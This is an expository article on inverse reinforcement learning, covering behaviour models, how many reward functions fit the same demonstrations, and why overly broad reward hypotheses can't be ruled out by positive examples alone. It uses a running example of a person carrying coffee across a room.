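# Inferring reward functions from demonstrations, and the problem of overly broad hypotheses

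## Demonstrations, reward functions and the task of inferring one from the other

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the goals of an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) from its behaviour. The input is a set of demonstrations, which record the states the agent encountered and the actions it took while doing a task. The output is a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of behaviour, with higher numbers for more desirable steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction. A designer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

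Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. A labour economist, for example, studies how workers choose between job offers and tries to infer their preferences. As Kang (2026) notes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, the data in both fields contain states, actions and the states that followed, but never the rewards.

### States, actions and returns

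Suppose a person carries a mug of coffee from the door of a room to a desk. Twelve routes lead across the room, all equally easy to walk. Six stay off a rug, and three of those also keep clear of a laptop on a low table.

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. A state fully describes the situation at one moment, which here means where the person stands and whether the mug is still full. An action is something the person can do in that state, such as stepping left. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after an action. For example, a step to the left nearly always moves the person one pace left, but occasionally the person trips and spills the coffee. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there.

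A policy is a rule that says which action or mix of actions an agent takes in each state, including states the person giving the demonstration never visits. A demonstration covers only the states that the person passed through, but it is what a learner can get in practice. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of cars merging onto a freeway. Nobody has a table of what a driver would do in every situation, but recordings of real merges exist.

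The reward function $R$ gives a number for each transition from a state $s$ through an action $a$ to a next state $s'$. To score a whole walk, one adds up the rewards and gives later ones less weight. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less. The total is the return:

$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

Suppose that every route takes eight steps, that arriving at the desk earns 10, that each step on the rug costs 1, and that $\gamma$ is 0.9. A route that avoids the rug has a return of $0.9^7 \times 10$, or about 4.78. A route that crosses the rug on its third and fourth steps loses $0.81 + 0.73$, so its return is about 3.24. The six routes that avoid the rug tie for best under this reward, and the laptop does not affect the return.

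The optimal action value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. An action is optimal if no other action in that state has a higher value, and a policy is optimal if it only takes optimal actions. Every such decision process has at least one optimal policy, and many have more than one, as with the six tied routes.

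### The problem as Russell and Ng posed it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) goes back to *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), a three-page conference abstract by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* gives the usual informal statement of the problem. A learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances. It may also have measurements of what the agent could sense, if those matter, and a model of the environment, if one exists. The learner must determine which reward function the agent is optimising.

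Andrew Ng and Russell formalised this two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They took a Markov decision process with the reward function missing, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, and asked which reward functions were consistent with that. Two of their three algorithms need the agent's entire policy. The third works from a finite set of observed paths through the state space, which they considered the more realistic case. They hoped to use these methods for apprenticeship learning, in which a machine acquires a skill from an expert, and scientifically, to find out what reward a natural system, such as a foraging animal, is optimising.

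Both works already raised the difficulty that much of the later literature addresses. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) credits Russell's abstract with observing that inverse reinforcement learning is ill-posed, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not single out one reward function. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in all three of their settings.

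### Why infer a reward instead of copying the actions

The first reason to learn a reward from behaviour is that people are bad at writing one down. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) says that it is typically very hard to create a reward function that never encourages unwanted behaviour. A designer who rewards arrival at the desk has left out the rug, the laptop and the coffee. Arora and Doshi make the same point with the merging car. A reward of +1 for matching the speed of the traffic leaves out the distance to the cars in front and behind, and the designer has to tune the reward again for each such omission.

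That is a reason to use demonstrations, but not yet a reason to infer a reward from them, since a machine could instead learn which action the person takes in each state and copy it. This is called imitation learning, and its simplest form is behavioural cloning.

A robot that copies a person's movements can fail when its surroundings change. If someone moves the rug, a robot that has learned "three steps forward, then two to the left" may walk across it, while a robot that has learned "reach the desk, avoid the rug" can plan a new route. Arora and Doshi trace this argument to Russell, who held that a reward function transfers to new conditions more readily than a policy does. Even a slight change in how the environment responds to actions can make an old policy useless, whereas the goal stays the same. The argument is sound for the person's true reward function but weaker for an inferred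 one, which may have fitted the person's behavior in the old room without capturing their actual goal.

Economists rely on the same property. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour alone can't be used to predict the effects of lowering it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Rawat and Rust's example from machine learning is Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred travellers' route preferences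 from 110 million trips and used them to recommend routes that scored 16 to 24 per cent better on a global measure of route quality.

A learner that knows the goal may also do better than the demonstrator. The essay *What is narrow value learning?* points out that imitation limits a system to the performance of the person it imitates. If the mug-carrier dawdles or sometimes bumps into a chair, a faithful copy will too. A learner with a reward function can search for a walk that the person would have liked better than their own. But to improve on the demonstrator, the learner must treat some of what the demonstrator did as a mistake, and it needs grounds for deciding which parts were mistakes.

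Inferring a reward can help even when the only goal is imitation. In an example from a reader's comment on the essay, a person does X half the time and Y half the time, and the learner can reproduce X but not Y. Behavioural cloning produces X half the time and a failed attempt at Y the other half. A learner that infers a reward can conclude that X must be reasonably good, since the person keeps doing it, and do only X.

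Finally, people can inspect a reward function. Researchers often write it as a weighted sum of features, $R = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots$, where each feature $\phi$ measures one aspect of the situation and each weight $w$ sets how much that aspect counts. If one feature marks steps on the rug and another marks closeness to the laptop, the two weights show what the learner has inferred about the person. Course slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a very similar task, in which a robot has to hold a cup upright and not move it above electronics. Its learned cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) uses about 95 yes-or-no features, some of which separate electronic objects from others. Inspection gets harder as the reward function grows. The one for Google Maps has 360 million parameters, too many for anyone to understand by reading a list of weights.

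### Two models of how reward leads to behaviour

A demonstration is evidence about a reward function only under an assumption about what a person with a given reward function would do. This assumption is called the behaviour model, and Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every IRL algorithm must have one.

Ng and Russell used the simplest model, perfect optimality, in which the person takes only optimal actions. If the mug-carrier crosses the rug even once in a hundred trips, the learner has to discard every reward function under which crossing it was worse than some alternative. In most decision processes only one action is best in a given state, so, as Rawat and Rust observe, perfect optimality also cannot explain why different people in the same state make different choices.

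The second standard model, Boltzmann rationality, allows for error. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but every action has some chance:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions open to the person in state $s$, and makes the probabilities add up to one. The positive number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Using the rewards from before, we can treat the choice of route as one decision made at the door and give all six rug routes the return of 3.24. With $\beta = 1$, any given route off the rug is then about 4.7 times as likely as any given route across it, and the person stays off the rug on roughly 82 per cent of trips. With $\beta = 3$, the ratio is about 100 to 1, and the person stays off the rug on 99 per cent of trips. As $\beta$ approaches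 zero, the person picks among the twelve routes at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability of a mistake approaches zero.

Even at that limit, the two models treat ties differently. Under Boltzmann rationality, a person who finds six routes equally good takes each equally often. Perfect optimality permits any mixture, including the same route every day. So if a person always takes one route, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality has some evidence that this route is better than the others, while a learner that assumes perfect optimality has none.

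There are several explanations for why choices might follow an exponential formula. One is that people make mistakes, but make serious ones less often. Economists prefer to say that people choose perfectly, but according to passing tastes that the observer cannot see. In a third account, known as causal entropy maximisation, the agent values some randomness in its own behaviour. Kang proves that the economists' version, with a particular distribution for the hidden tastes, and the entropy version predict exactly the same behaviour, so no amount of data could separate them. For a single decision, such as the choice of route, both also agree with the Boltzmann formula. Over several decisions they differ from it somewhat, because they take into account the randomness of the agent's later choices. An observer may therefore predict a person's choices correctly and still not know whether an odd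 choice was a mistake or reflected a passing taste, which matters a good deal if a machine is supposed to correct people's mistakes but respect their tastes.

The same record can support opposite conclusions under different models. Suppose the mug-carrier crosses the rug on one trip in twenty. If we assume perfect optimality, we infer that the person does not mind the rug. If we assume Boltzmann rationality with a fairly high $\beta$, we infer that the person dislikes the rug and crossed it by mistake. If the person systematically misjudges where the rug begins, neither conclusion is right. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how human preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. The models in use are fairly simple forms of noisy optimality, and they generate behaviour observably different from that of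 real people.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

How much this matters depends on how the inferred reward is used. Narrow value learning aims at good behaviour in a limited domain, with no expectation that it will carry over to new kinds of situations. *What is narrow value learning?* places most work on IRL in this category, including early algorithms meant to match an expert's behaviour, not exceed it. The best-known application is probably the helicopter that Arora and Doshi describe. Researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used reinforcement learning to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

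For such purposes an ambiguous reward can be harmless. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm that finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. A robot that only has to carry mugs across this one room as the person does can succeed even if it is wrong about why the person avoids the rug.

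Ambitious value learning has a much larger goal. The companion essay *What is ambitious value learning?* defines it as learning, from human behaviour, an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, for an AI system to maximise. (A utility function here serves as a reward function that may depend on the whole history of events.) The system should then exceed human performance and make the world better for people than they could have made it themselves. The proposal covers only the definition of good behaviour, and it assumes for the sake of argument that the learner has unlimited computing power and data. The learner may even observe what a person would do in any simulated environment if given false memories of the life that led there.

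Ambiguity matters more here because a powerful optimiser does not stay near the demonstrations. Two reward functions that agree on every walk the person has taken may disagree about a walk nobody has thought of, and the system will pursue whatever its own reward function scores highest, even with no demonstrator there to compare with. *What is narrow value learning?* adds that people have not yet developed criteria for judging truly novel situations. A reader of the companion essay objected that different life experiences would leave the same person with different values, so there may be no complete and consistent utility function to find. Its author replied that anyone who believes this should give up on every scheme in which an AI system optimises an expected utility, not just on ambitious value learning. If the objection holds, part of the ambiguity lies in the person rather than the data,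 and better inference will not remove it.

Suppose an observer records many of the mug-carrier's trips, and each follows one of the three routes that avoid both the rug and the laptop. The person may want to reach the desk, keep the rug clean and protect the laptop. They may care only about the desk and the rug, and stay well away from the laptop by chance. Or they may care only about reaching the desk, in which case any of the twelve routes would have done. Each of these reward functions makes every recorded trip optimal, so if we assume the person acts perfectly optimally, more trips along the same three routes would not rule any of them out. A robot that adopts the third reward function may carry the next mug across the rug or close to the laptop.

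## How many reward functions fit the same behaviour

The three reward functions that fit the mug-carrier's trips belong to an infinite family called the feasible set, which contains every reward function consistent with the data under a given behaviour model. In the best case for narrowing this set, the learner knows the correct behaviour model, the room never changes, and demonstrations are unlimited. Any ambiguity that remains comes from the problem itself, so an algorithm could remove it only by adding an assumption.

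### Ng and Russell's condition

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* described the feasible set exactly for a person who behaves perfectly optimally, starting with rewards that depend only on the current state. Let $a_1$ stand for whichever action the person's policy prescribes in a state. The policy is optimal if and only if

$$\big(P_{a_1}(i) - P_a(i)\big)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

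for every state $i$ and every other action $a$.

Here $R$ is the list of rewards, one for each state. $P_{a_1}$ is a table of transition probabilities. Its row for state $i$, written $P_{a_1}(i)$, gives the chance of each next state if the person follows the policy, and $P_a(i)$ gives the same chances for the alternative action. $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The inverse equals the sum $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$, which counts how often the person will visit each state under the policy, with later visits discounted. Multiplying it by $R$ gives the value of each state, which is the return the person can expect from there. The whole expression is the average value of the next state after the policy's action, minus the average after the alternative. The policy is optimal when this difference is never negative.

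The reward for the current state does not appear on its own in the condition. The person receives that reward whatever they do, so it cancels. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show this by deriving the condition from the standard test for optimality, which is that no single change of action improves the outcome. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) adds that if the inequality is strict everywhere, the policy is the only optimal one.

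A small case shows what the condition allows. Suppose there are only three places, the door, the hall and the desk, and at each step the person can move on or stand still. The person always moves on, and stays at the desk once there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the condition reduces to two inequalities:

$$R_{\text{desk}} \ge R_{\text{hall}}, \qquad R_{\text{door}} \le 0.1\,R_{\text{hall}} + 0.9\,R_{\text{desk}}$$

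Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for the door, hall and desk satisfy both. So do 0, −5 and 1, which describe someone who hates the hall but crosses it to reach the desk, and −3, −2 and −1, which describe someone who dislikes all three places, but the desk least.

Rewards of 0, 0 and 0 also satisfy these conditions. In the general condition, everything on the left multiplies $R$, so a reward of zero everywhere gives $0 \ge 0$ for any environment and any policy. It therefore makes every policy optimal, as does any reward that is equal in all states, such as 5, 5 and 5.

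For some behaviour these are the only rewards left. Imagine someone who paces back and forth between the door and the hall forever, although they could stand still in either. Moving to the hall must be at least as good as staying at the door, and moving to the door at least as good as staying in the hall, so the two places must have equal value and therefore equal reward. Komanduru and Honorio treat such cases separately, because the policy can never be strictly better than its alternatives and the slightest error in the estimated transition probabilities can upset the answer. (They also list a case in which only the zero reward fits, but it can't arise: the probabilities in each row add up to one, so constant rewards always pass.)

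If the reward can also depend on the action, we can write down a recipe that generates every member of the set. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives one for tasks with a fixed number of steps, following an analysis of unending tasks by Metelli and colleagues from 2021. For an unending task, choose any value $V(s)$ for each state. Then choose a penalty $c(s,a)$ of zero for each action the person takes, and of zero or more for each action they never take. The reward

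$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] - c(s,a)$$

makes the person's policy optimal, and every reward that does so has this form.

In a room with 100 positions and four actions in each, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. If the person always takes the same action in a given position, we can construct a reward function that fits this behaviour by choosing a value for each of the 100 positions and a penalty for each of the 300 actions not taken. These are again 400 numbers, and the only restriction is that the penalties can't be negative. Knowing an optimal policy completely therefore restricts the signs of some of the unknowns but doesn't determine any of them.

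### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone

The freely chosen values in that recipe are an instance of potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell analysed in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A potential $\Phi$ assigns an arbitrary number to each state, with zero for any state in which the task ends. Shaping adds the discounted potential of the state a step leads to and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves:

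$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In this version of the earlier walk from door to hall to desk, the walk ends at the desk, with a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for the step before. The return from the door is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. If the hall has a potential of 5 and the door and desk each have a potential of 0, the step into the hall earns $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$, and the step from the hall to the desk earns $1 + 0 - 5 = -4$. The return from the door is still $4.5 + 0.9 \times (-4) = 0.9$.

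A robot with the shaped reward gains nothing by going in and out of the hall to collect the 4.5 repeatedly, because going back from the hall to the door gives −5. Starting in the hall, a robot that walks straight to the desk gets −4, and one that first returns to the door gets $-5 + 0.9 \times 4.5 + 0.81 \times (-4) = -4.19$. Under the original reward, the same two plans earn 1 and 0.81. Shaping has lowered both by exactly 5, the potential of the state where they start. In general, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once along the way, leaving only the starting state's potential. The values of all plans from the same starting state therefore shift by the same amount, and their order stays the same.

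Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes that preserve optimal behaviour in every environment. In a particular environment, many other changes may preserve it too. For example, doubling the penalty for the rug does not change behaviour in a room where the person already avoids the rug.

Shaping is harmless for a robot that plans with the reward, but it undermines one reason for learning a reward, which is that people can inspect it. Someone who read the shaped rewards would conclude that the person loves the hall and dislikes arriving at the desk.

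*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that adding the same amount to the reward for every step is harmless only if the length of the task is fixed or otherwise controlled. Suppose we add 1 to every step of the walk. Going straight to the desk now earns $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$, after which the walk is over. Wandering between the door and the hall forever earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, so the best plan is never to reach the desk. In a task that never ends, the same addition would be a special case of shaping and would not change the best plan.

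Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action also leaves behaviour unchanged, as long as the average stays the same. Suppose the person trips and spills something one time in ten when squeezing past a chair. One reward function gives −10 for a spill and 0 for getting past safely, while another gives −1 for squeezing past, whether or not there is a spill. The expected reward is −1 in both cases, so someone who hates spills and someone who finds that corner slightly unpleasant will walk the same way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls this $S'$-redistribution, where $S'$ is the next state. It also allows any reward for impossible transitions, such as walking through a wall.

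One could avoid this by considering only rewards that depend on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate keep the dependence on the next state because averaging over next states gives the correct reward for only one set of transition probabilities. If those probabilities change, for example because someone moves the chair, the two reward functions are no longer equivalent.

### What each kind of demonstrator reveals

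Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues give a general way to describe how much ambiguity a kind of data leaves and whether that ambiguity matters. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that takes the true reward function and returns the data it would produce, such as a policy. Two reward functions belong to the same group if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, so every possible reward function belongs to exactly one group. With unlimited data, a learner can identify the group that contains the true reward function but can't narrow it down further.

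They describe the intended use in the same way, as a function $g$ from reward functions to whatever the user wants to compute. The ambiguity is harmless if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

so that every reward function in a group gives the same answer. A set of demonstrations may therefore be good enough for planning a route but not for predicting how annoyed the person would be about a footprint on the rug.

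Further processing of the data cannot reduce the ambiguity. Even a learner that had the exact optimal action values $Q^*$ could not detect $S'$-redistribution, because $Q^*$ contains only averages over next states. Optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies can both be derived from $Q^*$, so they leave at least the same ambiguity.

For optimal policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that the group consists of all the reward functions $R_2$ for which there is some function $\Psi$ of the state with

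$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

and with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under the true reward. $\Psi$ plays the role of a new value function. We can choose it freely, then reward each optimal action just enough to reach it and every other action less, by any amount. They call these changes optimality-preserving transformations. All the reward functions in the group have the same optimal policies, so the ambiguity is harmless for someone who wants to compute an optimal policy in the same room.

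This is consistent with Ng and Russell's condition, which the zero reward always satisfies, because Skalse and colleagues make a stronger assumption about ties. They assume that the person takes each optimal action some of the time. Under that assumption, if the mug-carrier only ever uses three of the twelve routes, the other nine must be worse. A learner can then discard the zero reward, along with the reward that only counts reaching the desk. Ng and Russell don't make this assumption, so both rewards stay in their feasible set. The assumption is a strong one because real people have habits. If the mug-carrier keeps to three routes only out of habit, a learner that makes the assumption will mistake the habit for a dislike of the other nine.

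A Boltzmann-rational person reveals more about the reward function than an optimal person does, because the frequency of their mistakes depends on how bad the mistakes are. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution. In the earlier example with $\beta = 1$, each route off the rug was about 4.7 times as likely as each route across it. The logarithm of 4.7 is about 1.5, which is the difference between the two returns. An optimal person would never cross the rug, so the learner could conclude only that the difference is greater than zero. If the person instead made random mistakes five per cent of the time regardless of the consequences, the mistakes would carry no information about the size of the difference.

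In the room with 400 unknowns, Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines all 300 penalties and leaves only the 100 values free. The same theorem holds for people who maximise causal entropy. Economists proved a version of it well before machine-learning researchers took it up. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) as well as Cao and colleagues.

These results assume that the learner knows $\beta$. If it doesn't, it also can't determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling the rewards and halving $\beta$ leaves the person's choices unchanged.

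### When the learner sees only trajectories

Demonstrations give a learner less information than the full policy would, but the difference is small if the person is Boltzmann-rational. Such a person has a nonzero chance of taking any action, so unlimited demonstrations eventually show what they do in every state they can reach. The only added ambiguity is that the rewards for unreachable transitions could take any value.

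An optimal person never visits large parts of the room. If the mug-carrier never steps on the rug, the demonstrations don't show what they would do there. The rewards on the rug are almost unconstrained, but Skalse and colleagues point out that they must not make it worthwhile to leave the usual path. For example, a reward function could give 8 for jumping in the middle of the rug, as long as the penalty for stepping onto the rug is large enough to cancel the gain. Under this reward function, a robot would behave perfectly if it started at the door, but would start by jumping if someone put it down on the rug.

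People can also provide other kinds of information, such as which of two recorded walks they prefer. Skalse and colleagues find that if people compare whole trajectories and make Boltzmann-style errors, the comparisons determine the reward function up to shaping with the same potential in every starting state, plus any change to unreachable transitions. Combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out reward functions that the other allows. But within one fixed environment, most of the sources Skalse and colleagues examined leave similar ambiguities, so adding comparisons to Boltzmann-rational demonstrations helps less than one might expect. They consider data from several environments more promising.

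### Which ambiguity does harm

Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity is not a problem for any of the standard behaviour models, as long as the robot uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. This is correct if the robot finds a truly optimal policy and the demonstrator treats ties as the theorem requires, but it is less reassuring if we relax either condition.

Robots often follow plans that aren't optimal. Suppose that one reward function gives a penalty of 5 for crossing the rug and 1 for passing close to the laptop, and that another swaps these penalties. Both make the same three routes optimal, so optimal demonstrations can't distinguish them. But if the robot's planning algorithm misses those three routes, the first reward function favours a route past the laptop and the second favours a route across the rug. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest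 that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not just the set of best ones. Boltzmann-rational demonstrations, which are slightly flawed, do preserve this order. The reward functions they can't distinguish differ only by potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution, which leave the order unchanged, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless here.

The scale of the rewards doesn't matter for most purposes, because multiplying them all by ten does not change which route is best or second best. It matters only when the robot has to weigh carrying mugs against something with its own scale, such as saving its battery or serving a second person.

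The most harmful reward functions in the feasible set are those that, like the zero reward, add ties between actions. A robot optimising one of these may choose differently from the person, which would not happen with a reward that differs only by shaping.

### Estimating the whole set

For about two decades, most researchers handled the ambiguity by adding a criterion to select one reward function from the feasible set. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues proposed estimating the whole set and postponing the choice. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, argue that the ambiguity had long held back the theory of IRL and that this change made progress possible. Because the feasible set is well defined, researchers can ask how many demonstrations they need to estimate it to a given accuracy. Estimating the whole set also separates what the demonstrations establish from what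 the designer adds afterwards.

The learner may be wrong about what the demonstrator does and about where actions lead, and both mistakes affect the estimated set of reward functions. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends an earlier bound on this error to tasks with several agents. For every reward function in the true feasible set, the estimated set contains one that differs from it by at most the sum of two terms. The first applies only where the learner credits the demonstrator with an action they never take. The second is the error in the transition probabilities, weighted by the values of the states involved, so a mistake about where an action leads adds little error if the possible next states have similar values.

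The 2021 definition required the demonstrator's policy to be optimal in every state, including those the person never reaches. Lazzati and colleagues object that a fixed set of recordings doesn't show what the person would do in those states, and that this information is unnecessary if the robot starts from the same place. They require only that the policy earn the highest possible return from the starting point. This weaker requirement makes the feasible set larger, but the learner no longer has to know what the mug-carrier would do in the middle of the rug.

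The learner may still not know where untried actions lead. If no recording shows anyone stepping over the low table, for example, the learner can't tell whether doing so would be a shortcut or cause a fall. Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two sets of reward functions. The inner set contains those under which the demonstrator is optimal wherever the untried actions lead, and the outer set contains those under which the demonstrator is optimal for at least one possibility. The true feasible set lies between them. Their algorithm, PIRLO, widens the outer set and narrows the inner one to allow for limited data, so that with high probability the true set still lies between the two estimates. Any reward function from the inner set then makes the demonstrator's behaviour exactly optimal, even if the learner has only a rough idea of the whole feasible set.

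The inner set is never empty. Lazzati and colleagues note that a reward of 0 for each of the demonstrator's actions and −1 for everything else always makes the demonstrator optimal. This reward is at the opposite extreme from the zero reward because it penalises everything the demonstrator didn't do, so a robot that follows it learns only to imitate.

The scale of the rewards also matters again when a learner works with the whole set of feasible reward functions. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli consider a learner that wants to limit its worst-case loss in a new environment. They construct a case in which some feasible reward functions make every policy optimal in the original environment but not in the new one. Because these rewards can be arbitrarily large, every policy available to the learner has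 an infinite worst-case loss. The learner can compare policies by worst-case loss only if the rewards are bounded.

Two theoretical papers from 2026 separate the effects of more data from those of better data. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study demonstrators who value some randomness in their own behaviour, with rewards that are weighted sums of features. They extend the identifiability results from finite tables to continuous states and actions, as in a real room. They also prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error itself. When the environment involves no chance and the model of the person is correct, no method can do substantially better.

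This guarantee covers only the weights that affect behaviour. If all twelve routes take eight steps and every walk follows one of them, a weight on the number of steps adds the same amount to every walk's reward, and no number of demonstrations will reveal it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the combinations of weights that demonstrations can't reveal are the same whatever the true weights are, so a designer can find them before collecting any data.

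In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask what a learner can infer from several people who are all imperfect. For each person, the learner needs an upper limit $\epsilon$ on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible return. The learner then finds the set of reward functions under which that person's shortfall is within the limit, and keeps only the reward functions that belong to every person's set. To remove the ambiguity of scale, Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to one. The remaining reward functions form a polytope, a flat-sided shape, which each additional demonstrator either shrinks or leaves unchanged.

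A new demonstrator is guaranteed to rule out some of the remaining reward functions if they spend enough time on combinations of state and action that nobody has tried before. The guarantee requires $\epsilon$ to be smaller than the discounted share of time they spend on new combinations, divided by the number of combinations already seen. If earlier demonstrators covered 20 combinations and the new one spends a tenth of their time on new ones, $\epsilon$ must be below 0.005. This is demanding, although with 100 combinations in total the average reward is only 0.01. Kim and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently varied group of demonstrators can narrow the set down to reward functions under which the ideal behaviour is optimal, even if nobody in the group comes close to that behaviour.

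Constant rewards still meet all of these conditions. Every demonstrator is optimal under a constant reward, so each falls within their limit, however strict it is. The guarantee doesn't exclude constant rewards either, because it requires only that the ideal behaviour be optimal, not that bad behaviour be worse. Kim and colleagues note that a standard solver may well return a constant reward unless the designer adds something to prevent it.

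## What makes a hypothesis too broad

The zero reward and the reward that counts only reaching the desk both fit the mug-carrier's trips. If the person cares about the rug, both are overly broad hypotheses, meaning they fit every demonstration but also allow behaviour the demonstrator would reject. This term is not standard, and researchers usually speak of reward ambiguity, degeneracy, partial identifiability or inductive ambiguity, which also cover harmless cases, such as two reward functions that differ only by potential shaping.

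### How to compare breadth

A reward function gives every route a score, but breadth is easier to see with a rule that just sorts routes into acceptable and unacceptable. We can turn any reward function into such a rule by accepting only the routes with the highest return. The zero reward then becomes "anything goes", which accepts all twelve routes. A penalty for the rug gives "off the rug", which accepts six. A further penalty for passing close to the laptop gives "off the rug and clear of the laptop", which accepts three. The conversion loses the size of the penalties, and reward functions that differ only by shaping become the same rule.

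One hypothesis is broader than another if it accepts everything the other accepts and more. "Anything goes" is broader than "off the rug", which is broader than "off the rug and clear of the laptop". Some pairs have no such order. For example, neither "off the rug" nor "clear of the laptop" is broader than the other if some routes cross the rug but keep clear of the laptop, and others avoid the rug but pass too close to the laptop.

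Whether a hypothesis is too broad depends on what the person wants. "Off the rug" is too broad if they worry about the laptop. If they don't, it is exactly right, and "off the rug and clear of the laptop" is too narrow because it rejects three routes they would be happy with. A hypothesis can also simply be wrong, like "always cross the rug", which a learner can reject after the first demonstration.

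The breadth of a hypothesis is also separate from the size of the hypothesis space, which is the collection of all the rules a learner considers. If the learner considers every way of sorting twelve routes into acceptable and unacceptable, it has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ rules to choose from, and twelve of them accept only one route. A learner that considers only the rule "anything goes" has the broadest possible hypothesis in the smallest possible space. But a large space usually contains many broad rules that fit the demonstrations. Once the person has used each of the three routes that avoid both rug and laptop, 512 of the 4,096 rules still fit, and all but one of these accept some route that nobody has demonstrated.

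### Why demonstrations never contradict a broader hypothesis

Each demonstration is a positive example because it shows a route that the person finds acceptable. A negative example would be something like the person stopping a robot at the edge of the rug. A broader hypothesis allows every route that a narrower one allows, so if the narrower one fits all the demonstrations, the broader one does too. Positive examples alone therefore can't rule out the hypothesis that every route is acceptable, however many there are.

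A learner can therefore correct a hypothesis that is too narrow more easily than one that is too broad. If it wrongly settles on "off the rug and clear of the laptop", it will discover the mistake the first time the person walks past the laptop. But it could watch the person for years without seeing a trip that conflicts with "anything goes", even if that hypothesis is wrong.

The best-known result about learning from positive examples is in E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). In Gold's setting, a learner hears sentences from an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right language. Gold proved that if the candidates include every finite language and at least one infinite language, no learner can succeed on all of them from correct sentences alone. Suppose a learner can learn every finite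 language. If a speaker keeps repeating a few sentences from the infinite language, the learner must eventually guess that these are the whole language. The speaker then adds another sentence from the infinite language and waits for the learner to make the same mistake again. If this goes on forever, the speaker eventually uses every sentence of the infinite language, but the learner never settles on a guess.

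With only twelve routes, a learner can avoid guessing too broadly by assuming that the acceptable routes are exactly those it has seen. This guess will be too narrow until the person has used every acceptable route, and then it will be right. In a real room, where nobody can list all the routes, it may always be too narrow.

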